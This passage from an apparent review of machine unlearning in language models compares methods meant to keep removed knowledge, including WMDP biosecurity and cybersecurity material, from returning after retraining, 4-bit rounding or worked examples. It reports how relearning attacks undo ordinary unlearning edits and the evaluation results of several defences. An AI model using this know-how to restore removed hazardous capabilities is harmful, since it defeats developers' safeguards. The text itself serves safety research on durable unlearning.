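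This supports the idea that LACUNA's separate groups make unlearning easier. But the training procedure also concentrated biology knowledge in particular weights, so the experiment changed both location and separation. The researchers measured collateral damage but didn't try to recover the knowledge.

The gradient formula gives one reason why the choice of weights could affect retraining. If $x_j$ is close to zero on the text used for retraining, the gradient is close to zero too and $W_{ij}$ hardly moves. An edit to weights whose inputs are active on forgotten material but close to zero on other text should therefore survive retraining on that other text. Chen, Hsieh and colleagues (2026), in *Distance Is Not Enough*, used this idea to score how closely an edit matches the weights that matter more for the forget set than for the retain set. They compared this score with a simpler predictor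 of resistance to retraining, the total distance the weights had moved.

Among 30 unlearned TOFU models, those with higher scores recovered less of the forgotten knowledge after retraining on both forgotten and retained data (rank correlation −0.78, compared with −0.36 for distance). Including the researchers' own pruning method, which uses the same principle as the score, could have inflated this correlation, but leaving it out barely changed the result (−0.74, compared with −0.10 for distance). The score mainly distinguishes edits to selected weights from edits spread across the model, and is much less reliable for ranking methods that edit the whole model. The explanation is also weaker when the retraining data includes forgotten material, because that material makes the same inputs active again.

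Chen and colleagues' explanation fits value vectors better than it fits LACUNA. A value vector has its own coefficient, so the whole vector can be inactive on unrelated text. LACUNA's groups share every row and column, so no input belongs to one group alone. Retraining in LACUNA also changed only the last two layers, so the edited weights couldn't have changed whatever their inputs were. The oracle's low leakage on email addresses must therefore have another cause. The simplest explanation is that gradient difference destroyed much of what the edited weights had learned, so the retrained layers had little left to use.

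### Are planted facts like ordinary ones?

Planting a fact lets researchers know where it is stored, but it may be stored in an unusual way. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to models trained with all their weights trainable. They chose 10% of the value vectors because this let the model learn about as well as full training. Their facts also came from fine-tuning on short questions and answers. Deeb and Roger's experiments suggest that facts learned by fine-tuning can be easier to remove than facts from original training.

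LACUNA is closer to pretraining in some respects. Its invented people appear in encyclopedia-style articles, forum posts and reviews, mixed with 4.3 billion tokens of general text. But the model had to store the details about each group of people in weights the researchers had assigned to that group. When each group was assigned 1 or 2% of the weights, the model couldn't memorise enough details to be useful. Even with 5%, it memorised less than a model trained without the restriction. A model free to use all its weights might well have stored the details in a different form.

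In ordinary recall, early MLP layers do most of the lookup and later layers do most of the extraction. Neither planting experiment reproduces this division, because both spread the chosen weights through most or all of the network. Their oracle edits target those weights precisely, but across many layers. The success of LACUNA's oracle is therefore no evidence that editing only a few layers, such as 5 to 7, would work. If anything, it shows how much such an edit would miss when a fact is spread across many layers.

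Hase and colleagues and Guo and colleagues used facts that the models had learned in their original training. This avoided artificial storage but left no independent record of where the facts were. Boglioni and colleagues point out that checking one localization method against another would be circular, because agreement wouldn't show that either was right. The best evidence on ordinary facts is therefore Guo and colleagues' finding that athletes' sports were harder to recover after edits to the lookup layers than after output-tracing edits, though this covers one simple relation with three possible answers.

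Many facts may not be stored in any small set of weights. Boglioni and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary models may not store memories so locally, and suggest confining sensitive data to chosen weights during training. In *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025), a model trained this way took 350 fine-tuning steps to regain the removed knowledge, compared with 50 for a model unlearned with RMU.

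## What makes removed knowledge harder to recover?

In LACUNA, the longest-lasting edits changed the weights that had learned the forgotten facts, but in an ordinary model nobody knows which weights those are. Researchers have therefore looked for other ways to make forgetting last. Some choose more carefully which parts of the activations an edit acts on. Others train a fresh network to imitate the unlearned model, or control what each weight can learn during the original training.

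### Changes that retraining reverses first

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, the researchers computed the principal components of Llama-3.1-8B's MLP activations on the forget set. These components are directions ranked by how much the activations vary along them, and a few dominant ones accounted for most of the variation. Gradient ascent moved the activations mainly along the dominant components, and retraining often reversed more than 90% of that movement. The activations moved much less along the minor components, but retraining also reversed a smaller share of that movement.

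A simplified theory explains the pattern. It treats the network as linear near its current weights, and assumes that the retraining text varies along the same dominant directions as the forget set. Let $\sigma_k^2$ be the variance along component $k$, $T$ the number of retraining steps and $c$ a constant. The share of the change that retraining reverses is then about

$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T}$$

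If the exponent is −3 for a dominant component, retraining reverses 95% of the change along it. For a component with a hundredth of the variance, the exponent is −0.03 and retraining reverses only 3%. Many forgotten facts share the dominant components, so training on any of them pushes in the same direction. Along the minor components, the pushes from different examples mostly cancel.

The researchers used this to design Minor Component Unlearning (MCU), which deletes the average activation and the dominant components from the model's vectors before computing the unlearning loss. They combined it with MLP Breaking, a method that trains each MLP layer's output to stop pointing in its original direction. They also tested it together with CIR ("collapse of irrelevant representations"), an earlier technique that deletes dominant components from the gradient instead of the loss. These are the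 results of Deeb and Roger's retraining test for the years of twentieth-century events:

| Llama-3.1-8B model | Held-out dates, before retraining | After retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 68.4% | not given | 65.1% |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0% | 51.5% | 60.8% |
| With MCU | 29.0% | 49.5% | 61.5% |
| With CIR | 32.7% | 39.4% | 64.6% |
| With both | 25.9% | 30.9% | 63.8% |

The last model's final score is close to the 25% expected from guessing, and the model loses little general knowledge. Most of the improvement comes from CIR, since MCU alone lowered the final score by only two points.

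On the cybersecurity questions from WMDP, adding MCU to CIR cut the rise in accuracy during retraining from 17.0 points to 5.7. That comparison overstates MCU's benefit, because the model without it started at 20.2%, below chance, and so had further to rise. Accuracy after retraining is a fairer measure, and MCU lowered it from 37.2% to 31.6%. The researchers didn't test whether quantization restores the removed knowledge.

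### RepSelect

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, develop the idea behind CIR, which two of them had introduced. Their method starts from the same weight gradient that explains LACUNA's localization scores, summed over tokens:

$$\Delta W=\sum_t g_t\,a_t^{\top}$$

Here $a_t$ is the matrix's input at token $t$ and $g_t$ is the gradient at its output. Patterns shared by many tokens dominate this sum, so an ordinary unlearning step mostly changes how the matrix handles those patterns.

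RepSelect first fine-tunes a temporary low-rank adapter on the forget set, which makes the model display the unwanted material more clearly. With the adapter active, it passes once through the forget set and adds up the gradients for each MLP matrix without yet changing any weights. It then decomposes each total into patterns and finds the strongest 512. If $v_i$ is the input direction of pattern $i$ and $\lambda_i$ its size, RepSelect replaces each input $a$ by

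$$a'=a-\sum_{i=1}^{512}\left(1-\frac{\lambda_{\min}}{\lambda_i}\right)(a\cdot v_i)\,v_i$$

where $\lambda_{\min}$ is the smallest of the 512 sizes. A direction ten times as strong as the weakest one keeps a tenth of its contribution. RepSelect treats the output side in the same way, so a pattern that strong keeps only a hundredth overall. Finally, the method applies the filtered change in a single step and discards the adapter. A run takes 5 to 20 minutes.

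To explain why RepSelect's removal of knowledge should last, Sondej and colleagues measured how much of each update fell within the 50 strongest directions they analysed. The share was 34% for a simulated attacker retraining the model on forbidden text, 33 to 41% for existing unlearning methods, and about 6% for RepSelect. Retraining therefore mostly changes the same directions as ordinary unlearning and leaves RepSelect's change largely intact.

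They also argue that the weaker directions are more specific to the forbidden subject, but their figures don't clearly support this. In one layer of Llama-3.1-8B, the ten strongest directions accounted for 19.3% of the variation on forbidden text and 4.5% on retained text, while directions 300 to 400 accounted for 5.0% and 3.6%. By this comparison, the strong directions are more specific to the forbidden subject. A simpler explanation for RepSelect's small side effects is that retained text varies little along any single weak direction, so changing one does little harm.

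In the main tests, Sondej and colleagues stopped each method once the model's predictions on Wikipedia text had drifted by a fixed amount. They tuned each method to do as well as possible after retraining. The table shows results for WMDP biosecurity questions on Llama-3.1-8B. Each figure is the average probability the model gives to a token of the true answer, and the retraining rows show the worst result over ten passes. The training data never included the test questions.

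| Test | Original | NPO | RepSelect |
|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | 16.0% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| Retraining on similar facts | 16.8% | 14.8% | 3.8% |
| Retraining on ordinary biology text | 16.6% | 14.2% | 2.1% |
| Retraining on Wikipedia text | 16.3% | 13.7% | 2.0% |
| 8-bit rounding | 16.2% | 13.8% | 2.0% |
| 4-bit rounding | 14.7% | 14.0% | 1.9% |

Retraining on similar facts moved RepSelect about 12% of the way back to the original model, and rounding didn't move it back at all. The NPO column provides little evidence about durability, because under this limit on side effects NPO had removed almost nothing that an attack could restore. Loosening the limit thirtyfold didn't help the competing methods much. After retraining, they all still gave the true answers a probability above 11%, compared with 0.5% for RepSelect. RepSelect lost about 22 points of MMLU accuracy at the looser limit, but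 its score hardly changed at the standard one (64.0% before and 63.8% after).

Across three models and five datasets, RepSelect lowered the probability of the targeted answers after retraining by 4 to 40 times as much as the best competing method. The datasets covered facts and two kinds of unwanted behaviour, and the absolute effect could be small on the behaviour datasets. For example, the per-token probability of answers that condone animal abuse was only about 13% lower after retraining than in the original model.

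Worked examples in the prompt recovered almost nothing from the RepSelect version of Llama, which scored 0.001 on the biosecurity questions, compared with 0.511 for the NPO version and 0.517 for the original. If this test used WMDP's usual four options, guessing would score about 0.25, so a score of 0.001 would mean that the model had mostly stopped giving valid answers, not just forgotten the right ones. Sondej and colleagues also tuned a separate version of each method for this test, so they haven't shown that one model resists both worked examples and retraining.

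RepSelect's developers tested it against two attacks designed around its filter, and both recovered less knowledge than ordinary retraining did. They ran one attack on two models and two datasets, and the other on only one model and one dataset.

A short proof supports the experiments. Suppose RepSelect removed the top $k$ directions completely, and an attacker's update had the same structure as the gradient on the forget set. The share of the attacker's update that overlaps with the directions RepSelect changed would be

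$$\epsilon_k=\frac{\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2}$$

With four patterns of sizes 10, 5, 1 and 1, and the top two removed, this is 2/127, or about 1.6%. The proof shows that the attacker would leave the edit mostly in place, but not that the answer would stay hidden, because the matrix's output also depends on the strong directions. Retraining could in principle restore an answer by adding something new along those directions, bypassing the edit without undoing it. The low scores on held-out questions suggest that this is hard for facts the attacker doesn't have, perhaps because so many facts share the strong directions.

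### Separate inhibitors for different facts

Other experiments suggest that one shared change hides many forgotten facts. If so, retraining on a few of them can bring back the rest. In *Layered Unlearning for Adversarial Relearning*, Qian, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) try to hide different facts through different mechanisms, which they call inhibitors.

Say the forget set has three groups of facts, A, B and C. The first stage unlearns A while training the model to keep B and C. The second unlearns A and B while keeping C, and the third unlearns all three. In the first stage the model has to hide A without affecting B, so it needs an inhibitor specific to A. Later stages can add inhibitors that cover more than one group. An attacker who retrains the model on B should disable the inhibitors that cover B, including any that also cover A or C, but the one specific to A should stay active.

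Qian and colleagues first checked this in a tiny one-layer transformer that predicts sequences of three symbols. Retraining on one forgotten task raised accuracy on the other by an average of 0.43 after ordinary unlearning and 0.17 after Layered Unlearning. Swapping parts between the two models showed that most of the protection was in the attention weights.

The main experiment used WMDP and Zephyr-7B, with RMU or SimNPO doing the unlearning at each stage. The researchers retrained the models on some groups of facts and tested them on the others. They used two kinds of retraining data, multiple-choice questions and ordinary text on the same material. Averaging over the six combinations in which the model was retrained on one group and tested on another gives these accuracies:

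| Method | Retrained on questions | Retrained on text |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 42.5% | 47.3% |
| Layered RMU | 38.5% | 46.5% |
| SimNPO | 50.8% | 50.5% |
| Layered SimNPO | 41.8% | 41.7% |

Layering helped SimNPO by about nine points with either kind of data. For RMU, most of the benefit disappeared when the attacker used text. The averages also don't show how much the order of the groups matters under RMU. Retraining on questions about C, the last group unlearned, brought accuracy on A to 26%, compared with 43% for ordinary RMU. Retraining on A, the first group, brought accuracy on C to 50%, which was worse than ordinary RMU's 45%, so layering didn't help against an attacker who had facts from the first group.

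Even where it works, Layered Unlearning hides the facts without erasing them. Deeb and Roger expected that a method could pass their test by hiding each fact separately, and Layered Unlearning is a partial example. An attacker with some material from every group would presumably disable all the inhibitors.

The method also takes longer than a single round of unlearning, and each stage needs its own tuning. The model has to distinguish every pair of groups, which limits how finely a developer can divide the forget set. Qian and colleagues counted only models that lost at most 10% of their accuracy on retained material.

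### Other ways to strengthen an edit

Sharpness-aware unlearning tries to anticipate the attack. Chongyu Fan, the lead author of SimNPO, proposed it in 2025 with a group of colleagues. Before each unlearning step, the program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would relearn the forget set, and computes the update from there. If $L$ is the unlearning loss, this approximates

$$\min_\theta\ \max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ L(\theta+\delta)$$

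This method is meant to keep knowledge from returning after any change to the weights smaller than $\rho$. Later comparisons by other groups have been disappointing. Sondej and colleagues combined it with NPO and tested it on biosecurity questions. After retraining, the probability of the true answers was 15.6%, slightly worse than the 14.8% for NPO alone. They reused NPO's settings and tried only two values of $\rho$, so a fuller search might have produced better results. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* also found that the gains were inconsistent and often came with some loss of general ability.

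Tian and Zhou, in *A Robust Unlearning Method with Adaptive Knowledge Guidance and Memory Preservation*, apply a similar idea to attention heads, which most of the other methods leave unchanged. They find the heads that matter most for the subject to be forgotten and disturb their outputs while RMU trains the rest of the model. They report that their method resists recovery better than RMU, NPO or DPO when an attacker retrains the model on a few examples from the forget set. Because the attacker uses those examples, part of any recovery could be new learning.

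In *Beyond Superficial Forgetting*, Guo, Wen and colleagues address the problem that a few "cover layers" can learn to mask knowledge stored in other layers. Once the cover layers suppress an answer, the unlearning objective is met, so further training changes the other layers little. Their method, KUnBR, first unlearns the whole model with gradient difference, then scores each layer by the average size of its gradient on the forget set. It takes the highest-scoring blocks of neighbouring layers and puts each one back into the original model, which has no cover layers. It trains the block to forget while the rest of that model is frozen, then returns the block to the unlearned model.

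On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, KUnBR did much better than gradient difference alone under Deeb and Roger's test. After retraining, accuracy on held-out WMDP questions was 38.8% with KUnBR and 62.4% with gradient difference. For historical dates, the figures were 36.0% and 68.3%. On Zephyr-7B the WMDP advantage was smaller (42.7% and 52.2%), and for invented birthdays KUnBR did no better than gradient difference.

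The method's results also depend on how the layers are divided into blocks. With other numbers of blocks, accuracy on the dates after retraining ranged from 15 to 50%, and it was sometimes lower than before retraining, which suggests that the measurement is noisy. Models unlearned with KUnBR mostly kept their general abilities in the reported tests, but the four scores for the historical-dates model are identical to RMU's and need checking.

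Two other methods deal with recovery routes that these experiments leave out. Sadhu and colleagues calculated that even a localized edit changes each weight by far less than a 4-bit rounding gap, so they designed their method, MANSU, to make changes large enough to survive rounding. MANSU traces which connections contribute to the forbidden answers and selects the ten most important MLP layers. It then edits those layers, except for the 1% of their weights that matter most for retained text. Finally, it enlarges any change smaller than the smallest rounding gap to the size of that gap.

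On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MANSU lowered accuracy on biosecurity questions from 76.3% to 43.0%, and 4-bit rounding then lowered it to 39.0%. MMLU fell only from 60.3% to 57.3%, but accuracy on the WMDP questions meant to be retained fell from 76.3% to 52.3%. Without the enlargement step, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 51.3% before rounding and almost the same after.

The enlarged changes are certain to survive rounding only for weights in the narrowest parts of the 4-bit scale, not for all weights as Sadhu and colleagues say. The other gaps are wider, so a change the size of the smallest gap can still round away. NPO did nearly as well in the same comparison, with 44.3% before rounding and 42.3% after. A model that still answers 39% of the questions correctly has kept some of the knowledge, and Qwen-3-8B kept more, with 58.1% correct after rounding.

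MANSU offers some evidence that location matters. When Sadhu and colleagues edited a randomly chosen set of the same size, accuracy on the forgotten questions was 50.0% instead of 43.0%, and the MMLU score was ten points lower. They report only one random set, and they measured the balance between forgetting and side effects, as most of the localization experiments did. Their main experiments didn't retrain the models.

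TULIP, a method from Kim and colleagues, chooses the layer to edit separately for each token of a forbidden answer. It uses the logit lens to find the earliest layer from which the right token stays at the top of the ranking. At that layer, it trains the residual stream to be perpendicular to the token's vector in the final matrix, so that the stream no longer supports the token. A second loss keeps the stream unchanged at every layer on retained text. On Llama-3.1-8B with ten TOFU authors to forget, the forget quality was 0.89. It was 0.81 with paraphrased questions and 0.92 after 8-bit rounding, but fell to 0.30 after 4-bit rounding, below LUNAR's 0.45.

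Kim and colleagues suspect that a change along one direction per token is too small to survive coarse rounding. The drop in forget quality doesn't directly measure recovered knowledge, since forget quality also falls if rounding makes the model differ from the reference in some other way. TULIP also trains the model against a fixed reader of its middle layers. Using a similar lens, Song and colleagues found that such training can improve the lens's reading without removing the knowledge. A retraining test would help show whether the knowledge is gone, but Kim and colleagues' main experiments don't include one.

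The researchers behind these edits chose their own tests, and the choices overlap less than one would like. This is what their main experiments covered:

| Method | Retraining, with held-out questions | 4-bit rounding | Changed prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepSelect | Yes | Yes | Worked examples |
| MCU with CIR | Yes | No | No |
| Layered Unlearning | Yes | No | No |
| KUnBR | Yes | No | No |
| MANSU | No | Yes | No |
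| TULIP | No | Yes | Paraphrases |

Even the methods in the first four rows can't be ranked, because they were tested on different models and questions and scored differently. RepSelect has the broadest evidence, but all of it comes from its developers.

### Training a new network on the unlearned model's outputs

All these methods leave most of the original weights in place. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) show why that is a problem even when the model's answers are perfect. They trained a small model (100 million parameters) on equal amounts of English and Korean text, then tried to remove its knowledge of Korean. For comparison, they trained a second model on the English text alone.

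They then fine-tuned the bilingual model until its output probabilities on text in both languages almost exactly matched those of the English-only model. Judged by its outputs alone, this was ideal unlearning. But when they retrained both models on Korean, the bilingual one learned it much faster. A third model, trained from random weights to match the same outputs, learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The same happened when the skills to forget were multiplication and division. All three models had nearly the same outputs before retraining, so the bilingual model's faster learning must have come from what remained in its weights.

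Companies already make smaller, cheaper models by distillation, which trains a student network to reproduce a teacher network's output probabilities. An unlearned teacher may still have a fact in its weights, but if the fact no longer affects its outputs, a student trained only on those outputs can't learn the fact from them. The student also starts from random weights, so it doesn't inherit any unused route to the fact. The text used for distillation can include the forbidden material, because the student learns to match the teacher's suppressed predictions rather than the text's actual next words.

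This argument depends on how well the teacher has suppressed the knowledge. The student learns the teacher's whole probability distribution, and repeated sampling has shown that unlearned models often still give some probability to a forgotten answer, so the student could learn that too. Lee and colleagues saw signs of this dependence when they replaced the ideal teacher with ordinary unlearned ones. Distillation slowed relearning for all three unlearning methods they tried, in some cases to nearly the speed of a model that had never seen the data. It helped least for RMU on arithmetic, where the teacher was also poor. That teacher still got 6.8% of the forgotten problems right and only 62% of the retained ones, compared with 1.3% and 80% for the best method.

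Starting from random weights costs a great deal of computing. A cheaper version, UNDO, damages the unlearned model only partly and then repairs it by distillation:

$$\theta_{\text{student}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise and $\beta$ sets its strength. With $\alpha=0$ the student is simply the unlearned model, and with $\alpha=\beta=1$ it is completely random. Values in between give up some resistance to retraining in return for a shorter repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60 to 80% of the computing. It needed labels for only 0.01% of the training data, whereas perfect filtering needs labels for all of it.

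For a large model, 60% of the original training is still far more compute than a RepSelect run of a few minutes. UNDO would make most sense for a developer who already plans to distill a model, since the unlearning step adds little compute to the distillation. The precise compute figures come from tests on small models and broad skills, such as a language or a type of arithmetic. Lee and colleagues report that UNDO also makes unlearning more robust on WMDP, which is closer to the problem of removing particular facts.

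### Controlling what the model learns in the first place

A developer who knows before training what the model shouldn't learn can also use gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and colleagues introduced in 2024. It controls which weights can learn from which text. Selective gradient masking, or SGTM, is a 2025 version of it.

Wybitul and colleagues used SGTM to separate biology from other subjects. The developer sets aside a small group of weights for biology. When a training text is about biology, the program computes the gradient as usual but sets it to zero for all the other weights, so the text updates only the biology weights. When a text is clearly about something else, the program switches off the biology weights while the model processes it. This trains the rest of the model to work without them, and they receive no gradient. Texts that the developer leaves unsorted update all the weights.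 After training, the developer can delete the biology weights.

SGTM, introduced in *Beyond Data Filtering*, resembles LACUNA's planted facts and oracle edit, but it is meant to make deletion possible from the start. The paper tested it on a synthetic bilingual task and on removing biology from models trained on Wikipedia. In both cases, it balanced forgetting and retained ability better than leaving the unwanted data out. Part of this advantage comes from how it handles mislabelled data. If a filter misses a biology article, ordinary training lets the article affect all the model's weights. In the bilingual task, very little of what the SGTM model learned from such missed texts ended up outside the weights set aside for unwanted data.

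Regaining the knowledge removed by SGTM took seven times as many fine-tuning steps as regaining it after RMU. The SGTM model did eventually regain it, but so would a model that never saw the data if someone trained it on enough biology. Without such a model for comparison, the number of steps measures only how much work an attacker has to do. SGTM also makes training less efficient, because each sorted text trains only some of the weights.

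Filtering is simpler because the developer removes the unwanted documents before training, leaving no edit to reverse and no hidden copy of the knowledge, except for whatever the filter missed. For this reason, *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning* uses a model trained on perfectly filtered data as its standard of success. *Deep Ignorance* (2025) proposes filtering as a safeguard for models with public weights.

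Filtering all the text used to train a large model is expensive, and errors are likely. It is also too late to filter once a model has been trained, such as when a person later asks a company to delete their record. A filtered model may also be able to infer a missing fact from related ones that stayed in the data, as an unlearned model can.

Filtering also doesn't stop a model from using information in its prompt. If a user pastes in a biography of Carmen Montenegro, or a search tool retrieves one, a model that never saw her name in training can still read that she writes historical fiction. The same is true after a perfect edit or after distillation, because all three methods change only what the model knows from its weights. That may be enough for a privacy request, because the company's model no longer holds the record. For hazardous knowledge, a capable model given the right documents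 could still explain and combine them, so the developer would also have to control which documents and tools the model can use. Someone running a downloaded copy could remove those controls.
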